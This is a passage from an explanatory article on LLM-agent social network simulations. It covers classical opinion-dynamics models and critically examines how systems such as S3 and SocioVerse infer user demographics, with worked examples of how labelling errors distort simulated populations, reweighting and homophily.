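# Simulating social networks with language models: do inferred demographics make the agents representative?

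## Simulated social networks and what it means for one to be representative

An agent-based simulation is a computer model of a group, built up from its individual members. The modeller gives each member characteristics and a way of behaving, lets the members interact, and observes what the group does as a whole. Ecologists use such models to study competing species, and traffic engineers use them to study jams. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) lists the basic parts as agents, an environment and interactions. In a simulated social network, each agent stands for one user, the environment is a feed or a discussion, and the agents interact by seeing one another's posts and perhaps changing their views.

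Researchers in a field called opinion dynamics wrote equations for that last step long before social media existed. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) puts the field's many models into one form: a network, a set of starting opinions, and a rule for updating them. An opinion is usually a number, for example from −1 (firmly against a policy) to +1 (firmly for it).

### Two classical rules

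The oldest of the standard rules is repeated averaging. The psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956 and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, its own included:

xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)

Here xᵢ(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

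In a network of three agents, A and C each give equal weight to their own opinion and B's, while B gives a third to each of the three. The weights come from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017); the starting opinions of +1 for A, +0.5 for B and −1 for C are invented. After one round, A has moved to 0.75, B to 0.17 and C to −0.25. All three eventually converge to 0.21, which is an average of the starting opinions with weights of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. B has more influence on the result because both of the other agents give weight to its opinion.

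This rule normally produces consensus. If every agent keeps some weight on its own opinion, and at least one agent can reach all the others through a chain of links, all the agents end up agreeing, however far apart they began. Real groups often go on disagreeing for years, so the rule describes them poorly.

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, dealt with this by letting people stay partly anchored to where they started. In the form now in common use, the rule is:

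xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − λᵢ) uᵢ

The new terms are uᵢ, the agent's starting view, and λᵢ, its susceptibility to influence, which lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 for everyone this is DeGroot's rule again. With λ = 0 an agent never moves. The same three agents, each with λ = 0.5, behave quite differently:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| DeGroot, round 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
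| DeGroot, round 2 | 0.46 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| DeGroot, final | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, round 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 | −0.63 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, final | 0.78 | 0.35 | −0.55 |

The outcome is also very sensitive to which agents are anchored. If λ is 0 for C and stays at 1 for A and B, everyone finishes at −1.

### A language model in place of the rule

In the newer simulations, a language model replaces the equation for opinion change. The model receives a persona (a description of whom the agent represents), a record of earlier events, and the posts the agent has just seen, then writes the agent's next post or picks its next action. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides such an agent into profile, memory, planning and action. Personas range from a single line to a long biography. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review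 of 63 studies, includes examples such as "You are a conservative person" and "Age: 73".

Language model agents can react to what a post says, whereas the classical rules reduce an argument to a number attached to its author. However, the researcher no longer sets λ or the weights. They still exist in a sense, since agents change their opinions by some amount when they read one another, but that amount depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and the researcher has to measure it afterwards.

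In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) measured how the opinions of language model agents change during discussion. They gave ten agents one-sentence personas, such as "a rural mechanic skeptical of EV practicality and cost", and starting opinions on electric car subsidies spaced evenly from −0.8 to +0.8. In each of twenty rounds, every agent wrote a statement, read everyone else's, and then rated six fixed survey items, which the researchers used to calculate its position. They ran the same protocol on six language models. The standard deviation of opinion started at 0.47 and ended at 0.34 with GPT-4.1, 0.16 with Claude Opus 5 and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule fitted the trajectories best for three of the six models.

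In the control condition, where the agents answered the survey every round without any discussion, the spread grew to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and shrank to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5. So part of what looks like social influence in these simulations is the model's answers drifting on their own. Agents with strongly worded personas all stayed on their assigned side of the question when they had no peers, but once discussion started, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did. The simulated societies were small, each condition was repeated only three to five times, and the only two issues tested were both economic. But the models ranked in a similar order on car subsidies and the four-day week (a rank correlation of 0.83), so the differences probably come from the models and not the topic.

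### Why demographics enter, and why researchers guess them

The classical theory included demographics from the start. Friedkin and Johnsen wrote first-round opinions as Y₁ = XB, where each row of X lists one person's characteristics and B holds the effect of each characteristic on opinion. Every later round also includes XB with a fixed weight, so a person's characteristics determine their initial opinion and keep pulling their later opinions back toward it.

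In a language-model simulation, an age or an occupation in the persona serves this purpose and usually two others. It shapes the agent's interests, meaning what it posts about and which posts it reacts to. It can also shape the ties between agents. People tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily), and a designer who builds the network on that principle needs to know which agents are alike.

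Platforms seldom publish their users' age, education or income, and most users don't state them. Researchers have posts, names and profile texts, and as Mou and colleagues put it, a profile built from social media is only implicit in the material. So researchers have a model or a human annotator predict the missing facts, as large systems such as S3 and SocioVerse do. An attribute predicted this way is *inferred*, while one that the person reported or that an official record holds is *observed*.

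Three things can then go wrong, and better labels fix only the first. A user's label may be wrong. The labels may all be correct, but the users may be the wrong mix of people. Or the labels and the mix may both be right, but the language model may still not write what a person of that description would write.

### Five things "representative" can mean

A simulated population is representative if it agrees with a real one on some stated measure, so whether it counts as representative can depend on the measure chosen. In an invented example, a town of 100 adults is arguing about a charge for driving into the centre. Half the adults are under 40 and half have a degree. A researcher builds 100 agents to match these figures.

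| | Real town | Simulated town |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 / with a degree | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Under 40 with a degree | 40 | 25 |
| Under 40 without | 10 | 25 |
| 40 or over with a degree | 10 | 25 |
| 40 or over without | 40 | 25 |
| Support for the charge | 80% of under-40s with a degree, 40% of everyone else | 56% in every group |
| Ties within the same age band | 80% | about 50% |
| Support a month later | 42 of the 50 younger, 14 of the 50 older | 38 of 50 in both age bands |

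The simulation exactly reproduces the marginal distributions in the top row, which are the shares of each attribute taken alone. It also gets the overall level of support right, since 56 of the 100 people in each town favour the charge, but it gets everything else wrong.

The simulated town has the wrong joint distribution, meaning the share of people with each combination of age and education. Young graduates are 40% of the real town but 25% of the simulated one. This changes total support because only young graduates are keen on the charge. Agents with perfectly realistic attitudes, mixed in the simulated proportions, would give 50% support instead of 56%. If age and education each shifted support by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, matching the marginals would be enough to get the total right.

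A simulated network can match a population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it, because its errors can cancel out. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared a model with people in an affordable-housing experiment and found that its errors about supporters of different parties partly cancelled out, so it could agree with people on an overall result while misjudging those groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) calls the missing property "structural consistency", which requires a model to be accurate for broad groups, such as men or the young, and also for narrow ones, such as low-income rural Black men in their twenties without a degree.

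da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, split group-level agreement into separate scores. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's answers, group by group. Adaptability compares the typical gap between groups in the model with the typical gap in the survey. Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of gaps, and it shows whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart. The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a zero on one of them makes the total zero. On a yes-or-no question the distance is just the difference between two percentages, and the simulated town is off by 24 points for young graduates and by 16 points for each of the other groups. That gives an accuracy of 0.82, which sounds respectable, from a model that has erased every difference between groups.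 Its adaptability, and with it the overall score, is 0.

The 0.82 is close to what the researchers found when they compared language models with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, on four questions and several hundred demographic groups. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of eliciting answers, median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Structure was the weakest score in 159 of them. The models' answers were usually fairly close to any given group's, but they largely failed to reproduce which groups resemble each other.

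Adding more agents does not reduce this kind of error. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), simulating more people reduced the random variation in the results but not the bias. Making each agent more accurate doesn't reliably help either. On a question about immigration, fuller profiles improved the individual predictions but moved the overall distribution of answers further from the real one, because the model chose "Quite good" more and more often.

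Agents in a social network also talk about more than one issue, so it matters which opinions go together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two models on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They prompted one with personas, and earlier researchers had trained the other on posts from particular demographic groups. The trained model came closer to the real answers on individual questions, while the prompted one did slightly better on the correlations between questions. Neither came close to the correlations in the human answers.

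Network ties affect opinions in ways that comparing survey answers will not show. If we cut the link between B and C in the earlier example, DeGroot's rule brings A and B together at 0.75 and leaves C at −1, whereas all three agreed on 0.21 before, even though the people and their starting opinions are the same. In the invented town, the real younger residents mostly talk to each other, as do the older ones, while the simulated residents hear from everybody. Language models also differ in whom their agents attend to. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents choose which peers to take seriously, the GPT-4.1 agents favoured those who already agreed with them, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference.

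The last meaning, correct change over time, depends on all of this and on how far agents move when they read one another. In the real town, the age groups move further apart during the debate and total support stays at 56. In the simulated town, where every agent sees a majority in favour, support climbs to 76 in both age bands. A researcher who checked only the total on the first day would have found no error. This meaning matters most for studying how attitudes spread, and researchers can't test it with a census table.

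### Representative of whom

All five comparisons need a real population to compare against, and there are at least three candidates. The broadest is a country, for which a census and large surveys exist. The second is the users of a platform, who differ from the country's population because they chose to join. The narrowest is the participants in a single event, such as the people who posted about one election debate. They differ from the platform's users as a whole because they chose to speak, and a few of them may have written most of the posts, so it isn't obvious whether to count people or posts. A set of agents that matches one of these populations will generally not match the other two.

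Many studies don't choose a specific population to represent. Of the 63 that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, 43% aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population" and 25% the users of some platform, such as members of a Reddit forum about journaling. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

The choice of which population to represent also determines whether researchers can check the result. For a country, they can compare the agents' inferred ages with the census. For a platform or an event, there is often no independent record of who took part. The inferred labels are then both the basis for the simulated population and the only evidence about the real one, so the two will match whether or not the labels are correct.

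## How existing systems guess who their users are

Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) guessed their users' demographics when they built *S³*, one of the first social network simulators based on language models. They searched social media for posts on gender discrimination and nuclear energy, turned the people who wrote them into agents, and added users connected to those people. They linked two agents if one followed the other on the platform. The resulting networks had 8,563 users for gender discrimination and 17,945 for nuclear energy. The researchers had the users' posts, self-descriptions and follower links, but not their ages, genders or occupations, so they predicted all three, using a different method for each.

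### Three attributes, three methods

The system predicts gender from the short descriptions users write on their profiles, using ChatGLM, a language model that handles both Chinese and English. The system's own data contained too few known genders to train on, so training used a public dataset from earlier research on social influence, which pairs such descriptions with genders. P-tuning v2 adapts the model by training a small set of extra vectors that go in alongside the text, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Given a description, the tuned model picks the more probable gender.

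The gender predictor was correct for 71.0% of the test descriptions. Its F1 score was 0.667, which combines the share of users given a label who belong to that gender with the share of users of that gender who were given the label. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one gender above a random member of the other, was 0.708. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the descriptions do carry information about gender. But not every description reveals the writer's gender, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and the model has to choose one anyway. At a 29% error rate, about 5,200 of the 17,945 agents in the nuclear network would have the wrong gender.

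To predict users' ages from their posts, the researchers tuned ChatGLM on blogs from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of English-language blogs with the bloggers' ages. On other blogs from the corpus, the mean absolute error was 7.53 years and the mean squared error was 128. The square root of 128 is about 11.3 years, compared with about 9.4 if the errors followed a bell curve with the same mean absolute error. Squaring gives extra weight to large misses, so most guesses were probably off by less than 7.53 years, and a minority by 20 years or more.

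To infer occupation, Gao and colleagues gave ChatGLM each user's posts and self-description and asked for the user's job, without training the model for the task. It returned 1,016 different answers, which a language model then merged into ten groups: education, administration, engineering, manual and technical work, logistics, medicine, finance, media, arts and entertainment, and a combined group for students and unemployed people. There is no group for retired people, homemakers, or users whose posts don't reveal a job. Gao and colleagues reported no accuracy for occupation and left supervised training to future work.

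When an agent decides whether to repost something, the prompt lists its guessed gender, age and occupation and tells the model to think like that user. The demographics also affect what an agent remembers, because each incoming message gets a relevance score based on its similarity to the user's basic attributes. The reasoning is that younger people care more about entertainment and middle-aged people more about politics. An agent with the wrong age would therefore remember different messages and react to them differently. Gao and colleagues compared S³ with older models of how opinions spread, but not with a version of S³ without the demographic labels, so the good match they report for attitudes can't be credited to the demographics.

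### From English blogs to a Chinese scandal

Gao and colleagues simulated two events that were news in China. One was the "eight-child mother" case, which came to light in January 2022 and set off arguments about sexual assault and feminism. The other was Japan's decision to release nuclear wastewater into the sea. The age predictor, however, was trained on English blogs collected by 2006, so it was tested on a different language, kind of writing and decade from those it was used on.

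Some of what the model learned may carry over. In either language, someone who writes about school exams is probably young and someone who writes about grandchildren is probably older. But slang, abbreviations and emoticons are good clues to an English blogger's age, and most have no Chinese equivalent. Clues from subject matter may also be weaker here. Bloggers write about anything, while many users entered the S³ network because they had posted about nuclear energy, which teenagers and pensioners can discuss in similar terms. Blog posts also tend to be several paragraphs long, while social media posts are often a sentence or two.

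The test was also favourable because Gao and colleagues kept the distribution of ages similar in the training and test blogs. When a text gives few clues to its author's age, a model can guess an age that was common in training, which works well as long as the same ages are common in the test. If the Chinese users were older than the bloggers, these guesses would be too low.

The age error in the simulation is probably at least 7.53 years, but there is no upper estimate. Asking a few hundred of the users being simulated for their age would have provided one. The gender predictor has a milder version of the problem, since its training texts were at least social media profiles.

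### SocioVerse and its ten million users

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to far more people and attributes in *SocioVerse*, and checked it more thoroughly. Their pool has 1,006,517 users of X and 9,158,404 users of Rednote (also known as Xiaohongshu), a Chinese app where people share notes on shopping, travel and daily life. The number of X users is exactly the same as in the voter pool of their previous election simulator, *ElectionSim* (2024). For *ElectionSim*, they collected tweets from 2020 and cut 9.6 million users to about a million, partly by dropping posts in languages other than English to better reflect Americans. That filter would also keep many users in Britain, India and Nigeria.

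The SocioVerse pipeline has six steps:

1. The researchers collect each user's ID, posts, and counts of likes and comments (plus reposts on X). To protect privacy they take nothing else, so there are no names, photos or self-descriptions.
2. They remove likely bots and advertisers, meaning any user whose posts repeat the same words too often.
3. On a sample of users, three language models label each attribute separately, and the majority answer wins. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet vote on both platforms. The third vote comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro on X and from Qwen2.5-72b on Rednote.
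4. Seven professional annotators label the same users again without seeing the models' answers, with at least two people checking each item.
5. The majority labels for 10,000 users per platform become training data for small text classifiers, one per attribute.
6. The classifiers label everyone in the pool.

The last two steps save money, since running three large models over ten million users would be expensive.

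There is much less evidence per person for Rednote than for X. The pool holds 30 posts for each X user, but only about 4.5 for the average Rednote user. The X classifiers also accept up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per user, compared with 512 for the Rednote classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues report how often each model, and the vote, gave the same label as the annotators:

| | X | Rednote |
|---|---|---|
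| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.723 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.659 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.713 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72b | – | 0.846 |
| Majority vote | 0.956 | 0.849 |

Voting clearly helped on X, but on Rednote it was hardly better than Qwen2.5-72b alone, and GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 18 points lower than on X. This could be due to the language, the smaller number of posts, or the different set of attributes, but the figures don't show which.

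A majority vote can correct mistakes that the models make separately, but not an assumption that all three share. On X, if the three models departed from the annotators independently on a two-way label, their majority would match the annotators about 94% of the time, which is close to the 95.6% that Zhang and colleagues found. So most of the disagreements look like separate mistakes.

### What the agreement scores measure

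The annotators were also guessing, because they worked from the users' posts and could not ask the users their ages. The 0.956 therefore measures how often people and models draw the same conclusion from the same text, not how often either is right.

Suppose a pool has 50 men and 50 women, and 20 of the women post only about football. Three models and two human annotators all label those 20 as men and everyone else correctly. The models and annotators agree 100% of the time, but their accuracy is 80%, and the pool appears to be 30% women. The agreement score would not reveal the error. This example is invented, but similar errors could plausibly occur in practice, because language models learn from text that people wrote and probably pick up many of the same stereotypes about who writes what.

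Low agreement between the vote and the annotators is evidence of error, because when their labels differ, at least one of them is wrong. They differed on 15.1% of the Rednote labels, so at least one of them must have been wrong on at least half of those, or about 7.5% of all labels. High agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, though it is stronger for attributes that people state outright, such as a job in "I'm a nurse on nights this week", than for attributes that the reader has to infer from tone or interests.

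Chance also inflates the scores. If 90% of users belong to one category, two guessers who ignore the posts and each pick that category 90% of the time will agree on 82% of users. The figures in the table are raw agreement rates that combine all the attributes, so they could be high even if agreement on one difficult attribute is low.

The better comparison is with people whose attributes the researcher already knows. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) made this comparison with 27 dummy X accounts, and age was the hardest attribute to infer. S³ was tested against known genders and ages, but on different people from different datasets. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with self-reports.

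### Fifteen attributes, six with a tested classifier

The classifiers add another layer of guessing because Zhang and colleagues trained them on the models' majority votes. The test labels presumably came from the same source, so a high score means that the classifier imitates the vote well.

| Attribute | Platform | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Rednote | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| Gender | Rednote | 0.926 | 0.958 |
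| Age | Rednote | 0.925 | 0.920 |
| Age | X | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Gender | X | 0.875 | 0.904 |
| Party | X | 0.849 | 0.846 |
| Ideology | X | 0.810 | 0.807 |
| Race | X | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| Consumption level | Rednote | 0.749 | 0.748 |

On X, the classifier agrees with the vote least often on race, where they differ for more than one user in five. If the vote matched the annotators on race as often as it did overall (95.6%), the classifier and the annotators would agree on between 73.5% and 82.3% of users, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap. How often the classifier or the annotators match the users' own account of their race is unknown.

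The highest scores may be due largely to unbalanced categories. With two categories, F1 can exceed accuracy only if the category it measures accounts for more than half of the correct answers. If the Rednote gender scores (accuracy 0.926, F1 0.958) use the ordinary two-category F1, the larger gender made up between 84% and 92% of the test users. Always guessing that gender would have given an accuracy between 0.84 and 0.92. The same calculation for X puts the larger gender at 59% to 71%, so the lower score of 0.875 there is more impressive.

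Zhang and colleagues list 15 attributes for their users and write in the main text that a specialised classifier infers each one. Their appendix describes five classifiers for X and four for Rednote, which together cover six of the attributes: gender, age, race, party, ideology and education (Rednote only). The remaining classifier predicts consumption level, which isn't on the list.

The remaining nine attributes are vocation, income, settlement type, region, employment, marital status, religion, personality and hobbies. The three language models vote on these directly, and only for the users whom the researchers have picked for a particular simulation. This may work as well as using classifiers, since the classifiers imitate the vote. But Zhang and colleagues give no separate score for any of the nine, and people rarely mention several of them in posts. The models probably can't infer a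 user's income from 30 tweets as reliably as their gender.

The personas in the SocioVerse election simulation have twelve attributes, but only five had a tested classifier on X. Zhang and colleagues used the same five to adjust the mix of agents to match official totals. The other seven, including income, education and religion, go into the personas with no published error rate.

### What later simulators do

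Systems still commonly guess who their users are from posts. *PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a sandbox for testing platform policies such as recommendation rules, builds user profiles from posts and account data on X and Weibo. Each profile summarises what the user visibly does on the platform (interests, posting style and interaction habits) and guesses a "likely identity", such as a profession. A persona like this exposes the simulation to fewer hidden errors than one with a guessed age, race and income, but it gives researchers nothing to compare with a census.

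Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further in *HAG* by testing their method against inferred demographics. HAG generates a population of agents to suit a topic, such as the people who discuss climate change. Testing it required knowing who really discusses each topic, which no dataset recorded. So they had GPT-4o read posts on Bluesky and reviews on Amazon and IMDb, and infer each writer's age, gender, education, income, occupation and social class. They treated these inferences as "ground truth" and found that HAG reduced population errors by an average of 37.7% compared with other methods. This figure measures closeness to the population that GPT-4o inferred, so a generating model that shares GPT-4o's assumptions about who likes musical instruments or *Joker* would score well regardless of who the reviewers actually were.

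Chen and colleagues had ten doctoral students in sociology review a sample of the inferences. The agreement rate was 92%, though this figure covers both the inferred personas and GPT-4o's scores in a separate judging task. Three runs on the same texts gave consistent personas 95.8% of the time, which is evidence of stability but little evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same wrong guess. In the most informative check, they took texts in which people state a fact such as their income or religion, deleted the statement, and ran the inference again. The model answered "Unknown" in 94.3% of cases.

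This eases the worry that the model invents labels, but it raises another problem. If the model labels only people who state their income online, the benchmark describes only that sort of person, and if it labels everyone, many labels will be guesses. The instructions also seem to conflict. The model was supposed to return "Unknown" when the text gave too few clues, yet one of the printed prompts tells it to choose the most common option when unsure, which would make the inferred population look more uniform than the real one.

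*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reuses the X and Rednote pools and their inferred tags, now with ten searchable fields on X and eight on Rednote, and adds three open collections of synthetic personas. If the main pool lacks an attribute that a study needs, the software takes it from a similar record in another pool. If no pool has it, a model generates a value to fit the persona's existing demographics. An agent's religion might therefore be a guess based on an age and a race that were themselves guesses. The software records where each attribute came from, so users can see which ones are synthetic. According to the paper, representativeness comes from the step that adjusts the agents to match target totals, not from the pool.

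Other simulators take demographics from official statistics instead of inferring them from posts. *FlockVote* (2025), an American election simulator, draws 1,000 agents per state from the 2023 American Community Survey and the 2020 religion census. It uses joint distributions for attributes that the researchers consider linked, such as state, race and sex, and draws the rest independently. Each attribute then appears at a realistic rate, but any real link between the independently drawn ones is lost, as the link between age and education was in the invented town.

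Sampling demographics from real statistics doesn't guarantee that the final set of agents is representative. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gave 15,000 agents an age, gender and education from a real distribution, then dropped the 1,165 that did nothing during the simulation. If agents with some personas were more likely to do nothing, the remaining 13,835 no longer match that distribution.

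Some researchers take users' attributes from the platform's own records where those records cover them. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) sets each agent's political leaning, toxicity and activity level from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. Others use a rough profile. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which recreates a technology forum, gives its agents ages from 18 to 60 and education from high school to a PhD. Only their politics are based on the real forum, through four right-of-centre groups with fixed shares. These shares are rules of thumb, and the researchers don't offer them as estimates of the true membership.

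Censuses don't record opinions, so some simulators that start from census data infer agents' politics from their demographics. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) draws agents from South Korean census records, adds occupations and news habits that fit each agent's age, education and region, and then adds political beliefs. Building the agents in stages makes it possible to check each stage separately.

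Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, simulate a large Facebook experiment on whether messages from friends make people vote. They took 20,000 demographic profiles from a US census file, which they cite to a 1994 source, and matched them at random to positions in a real Twitter follower network. A small model then chose each agent's interests and close friends and adjusted whom the agent followed. After that, Claude Sonnet 4 gave every agent a political stance based on its demographics, with labels such as "moderate swing voter" or "conservative-leaning low-turnout". They describe no check of these stances against real voters.

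The stances matter because they include how often the agent votes, and voting is the outcome the experiment measures. One sample agent is a 28-year-old Black man with a bachelor's degree who works long hours in a repair trade. His assigned stance is "Slight center-left, rarely votes". Whenever he looks at his feed, the prompt requires him to base his stated likelihood of voting on that stance and includes his previous answer. On election day the prompt includes both again, and he doesn't vote.

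## What wrong labels do to a simulated population

A classifier will distort a simulated population even if it errs equally often for everyone, whatever their opinions. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 30% of them women, and that 60% of the women and 40% of the men favour a policy. A classifier guesses each user's gender with 71% accuracy, the rate Gao and colleagues reported for S³. They gave only an overall rate, so the example assumes that it is the same for women and men.

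| | Really women | Really men | Total | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred women | 213 | 203 | 416 | 209 (50.2%) |
| Inferred men | 87 | 497 | 584 | 251 (43.0%) |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 460 (46.0%) |

In a population of 300 women and 700 men, the classifier labels 41.6% of users as women. It correctly labels 71% of the women, but it also labels 29% of the men as women, and those 203 men make up nearly half of the inferred women. The share is too high because there are more men to mislabel. If the platform had equal numbers of women and men, the mistakes would cancel and the share would be correct.

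The 20-point gap in support has shrunk to about 7 points because each inferred group mixes women and men, which pulls the two averages together. Statisticians call this attenuation. The fraction of the gap that remains equals the difference between the two groups' real shares of women. Women make up 51.2% of the inferred women and 14.9% of the inferred men, so 36.3% of the gap remains.

Attenuation of this size occurs in real data. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026, *Who Gets Counted?*) inferred the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names and, for some tools, their addresses. These voters' self-reported race is on the state's voter file. Among them, 73.3% of Black people and 20.4% of White people are registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. When the researchers treated each tool's labels as correct, every tool understated the gap, by between 36% and 65%.

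### Reweighting the wrong groups

Suppose a researcher wants the agents to represent a country where half the adults are women, and gives the inferred women more weight until they count for half the population. Women make up only 51.2% of that group and 14.9% of the inferred men, so the weighted population is really about 33% women. The weighting raises the share of women by 3 points, when it needed to raise it by 20. Support for the policy goes from 46% to 46.6%, but it would be 50% if half the population were really women. The inferred genders would still match the census, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

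Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tried this kind of adjustment on 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 American counties. They inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from their tweets, reweighted the users to match each county's census totals, and used the reweighted language to predict four county health statistics. Unweighted predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the real figures. Weighting on all four attributes together reduced it to 0.541, and weighting on age alone reduced it to 0.487.

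One cause was that the estimated ages bunched too closely around the average of the training data. The typical county's Twitter users had an estimated median age of 22, while national survey data put it at about 29. With so few users in the older age bands, the weights on those users became extreme. Stretching the estimates to fit the known national age distribution of Twitter users raised the four-attribute result from 0.541 to 0.588. Merging thinly populated bands as well raised it to 0.649, slightly better than no weighting. Some of the damage came from small samples, so the experiment doesn't isolate labelling error, but it does show that a standard correction can make results worse when the demographics are estimates.

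### Selecting a user or writing a prompt

The 7-point gap and the 33% are based on the assumption that each agent keeps the opinions of the real user behind it. In that case, the label affects only who gets into the simulation and how much each person counts. Many simulators also write the label into the persona. If the classifier labels a man as a woman, the prompt then tells the model to write as a woman, and the agent's opinions may reflect the label rather than the man's own views.

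The table compares the two extremes. In one, an agent's attitude comes entirely from the real user's posts. In the other, it comes entirely from the gender in the prompt, and the model is assumed to portray both genders perfectly.

| | Correct labels | Label only selects the user | Label only goes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support on the platform | 46% | 46% | 48.3% |
| Gap between inferred women and inferred men | 20 points | 7 points | 20 points |
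| Support after reweighting to half women | 50% | 46.6% | 50% |

A label in the prompt looks much safer here because the only error is in the platform's total, which includes too many female personas, and reweighting removes that error. This works only because the real users no longer contribute anything to the agents. A researcher could get the same agents without collecting any posts, by writing "woman" in half the prompts and "man" in the other half.

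Most systems are somewhere in between. SocioVerse uses its labels in both ways, so one wrong label does both kinds of damage. A wrong label in the prompt does more harm when the model reacts strongly to it. If the model largely ignores the label, it has little effect, whether right or wrong. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), removing demographic and personality information from the personas had no consistent effect on how faithfully the models reproduced people's changes of mind. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that the main cause of polarised networks was the instructions inside the personas and not just the demographic labels.

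### Ties between users

Labelling errors weaken measured homophily more than they weaken gaps in attitude, because a tie has two ends and the classifier can be wrong about either. The arithmetic is simplest when the two groups are the same size, the errors are equally common in both, and an error at one end of a tie says nothing about the other. Score each tie +1 if it joins two people of the same gender and −1 if it joins a woman and a man. An error at one end flips the score, and errors at both ends flip it back. With accuracy a, each end multiplies the expected score by a − (1 − a), which is 2a − 1, so

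measured homophily = (2a − 1)² × real homophily

At 71% accuracy, labeling errors multiply the average score by 0.42², or about 0.18. If 80% of the real ties are between people of the same gender, the true average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the measured score is 0.106. That corresponds to about 55% same-gender ties, so a strongly divided network looks almost perfectly mixed.

Wrong labels usually distort measurements more when groups differ in size. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, generated networks of 10,000 people with a 20% minority and labelled them with a 20% error rate. The minority appeared to be about 30% of the population. On a homophily scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means random mixing, the real value was 0.42, but the measured value was on average 0.35 too low, so the minority appeared to mix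 almost at random.

### What happens when the agents start talking

These errors carry over into attitude dynamics under the averaging rule that DeGroot generalised. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, studied the version in which each person gives equal weight to every contact. A person's influence on the final consensus is then proportional to their number of ties.

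Suppose every agent on the platform with 30% women has equally many ties and starts at its group's average opinion, 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. With correct labels, the agents settle at 0.46. If the simulator sets the starting opinions from the inferred genders, the agents settle at 0.483. This error is small, but it can be much larger if the mislabelled accounts are well connected. Mislabelling a single account that holds a tenth of all the ties would move the final opinion by 0.02, almost as much as the 290 evenly spread mistakes do.

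Wrong labels distort how the agents reach agreement more than what they finally agree on. Golub and Jackson showed that homophily slows this kind of averaging, because people hear mostly from their own group. With two equal groups and 80% of ties inside each, the gap between the groups shrinks to 60% of its previous size every round. The next table gives the gap, in points, between agents labelled as women and agents labelled as men on a large platform that is half women. The classifier is again right 71% of the time.

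| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Real ties, starting opinions from inferred gender | 20 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Starting opinions from users' posts, ties built from inferred gender | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Ties and starting opinions both from inferred gender | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

In the second row the gap nearly vanishes in a single round because the simulator assigned opinions by label but built the network from people's real genders, so each agent hears an almost even mix of both opinions. A researcher could easily mistake this for persuasion. In the last row the opinions and the network both depend on the same labels, so the errors create no mismatch between them and the result is correct. This requires equal numbers of men and women; with 30% women, the simulation would also have the wrong gender mix. Language-model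 agents don't follow the averaging rule exactly, so these figures are a guide to the direction of the error but not to its size in a real simulation.

### Errors that fall on one group

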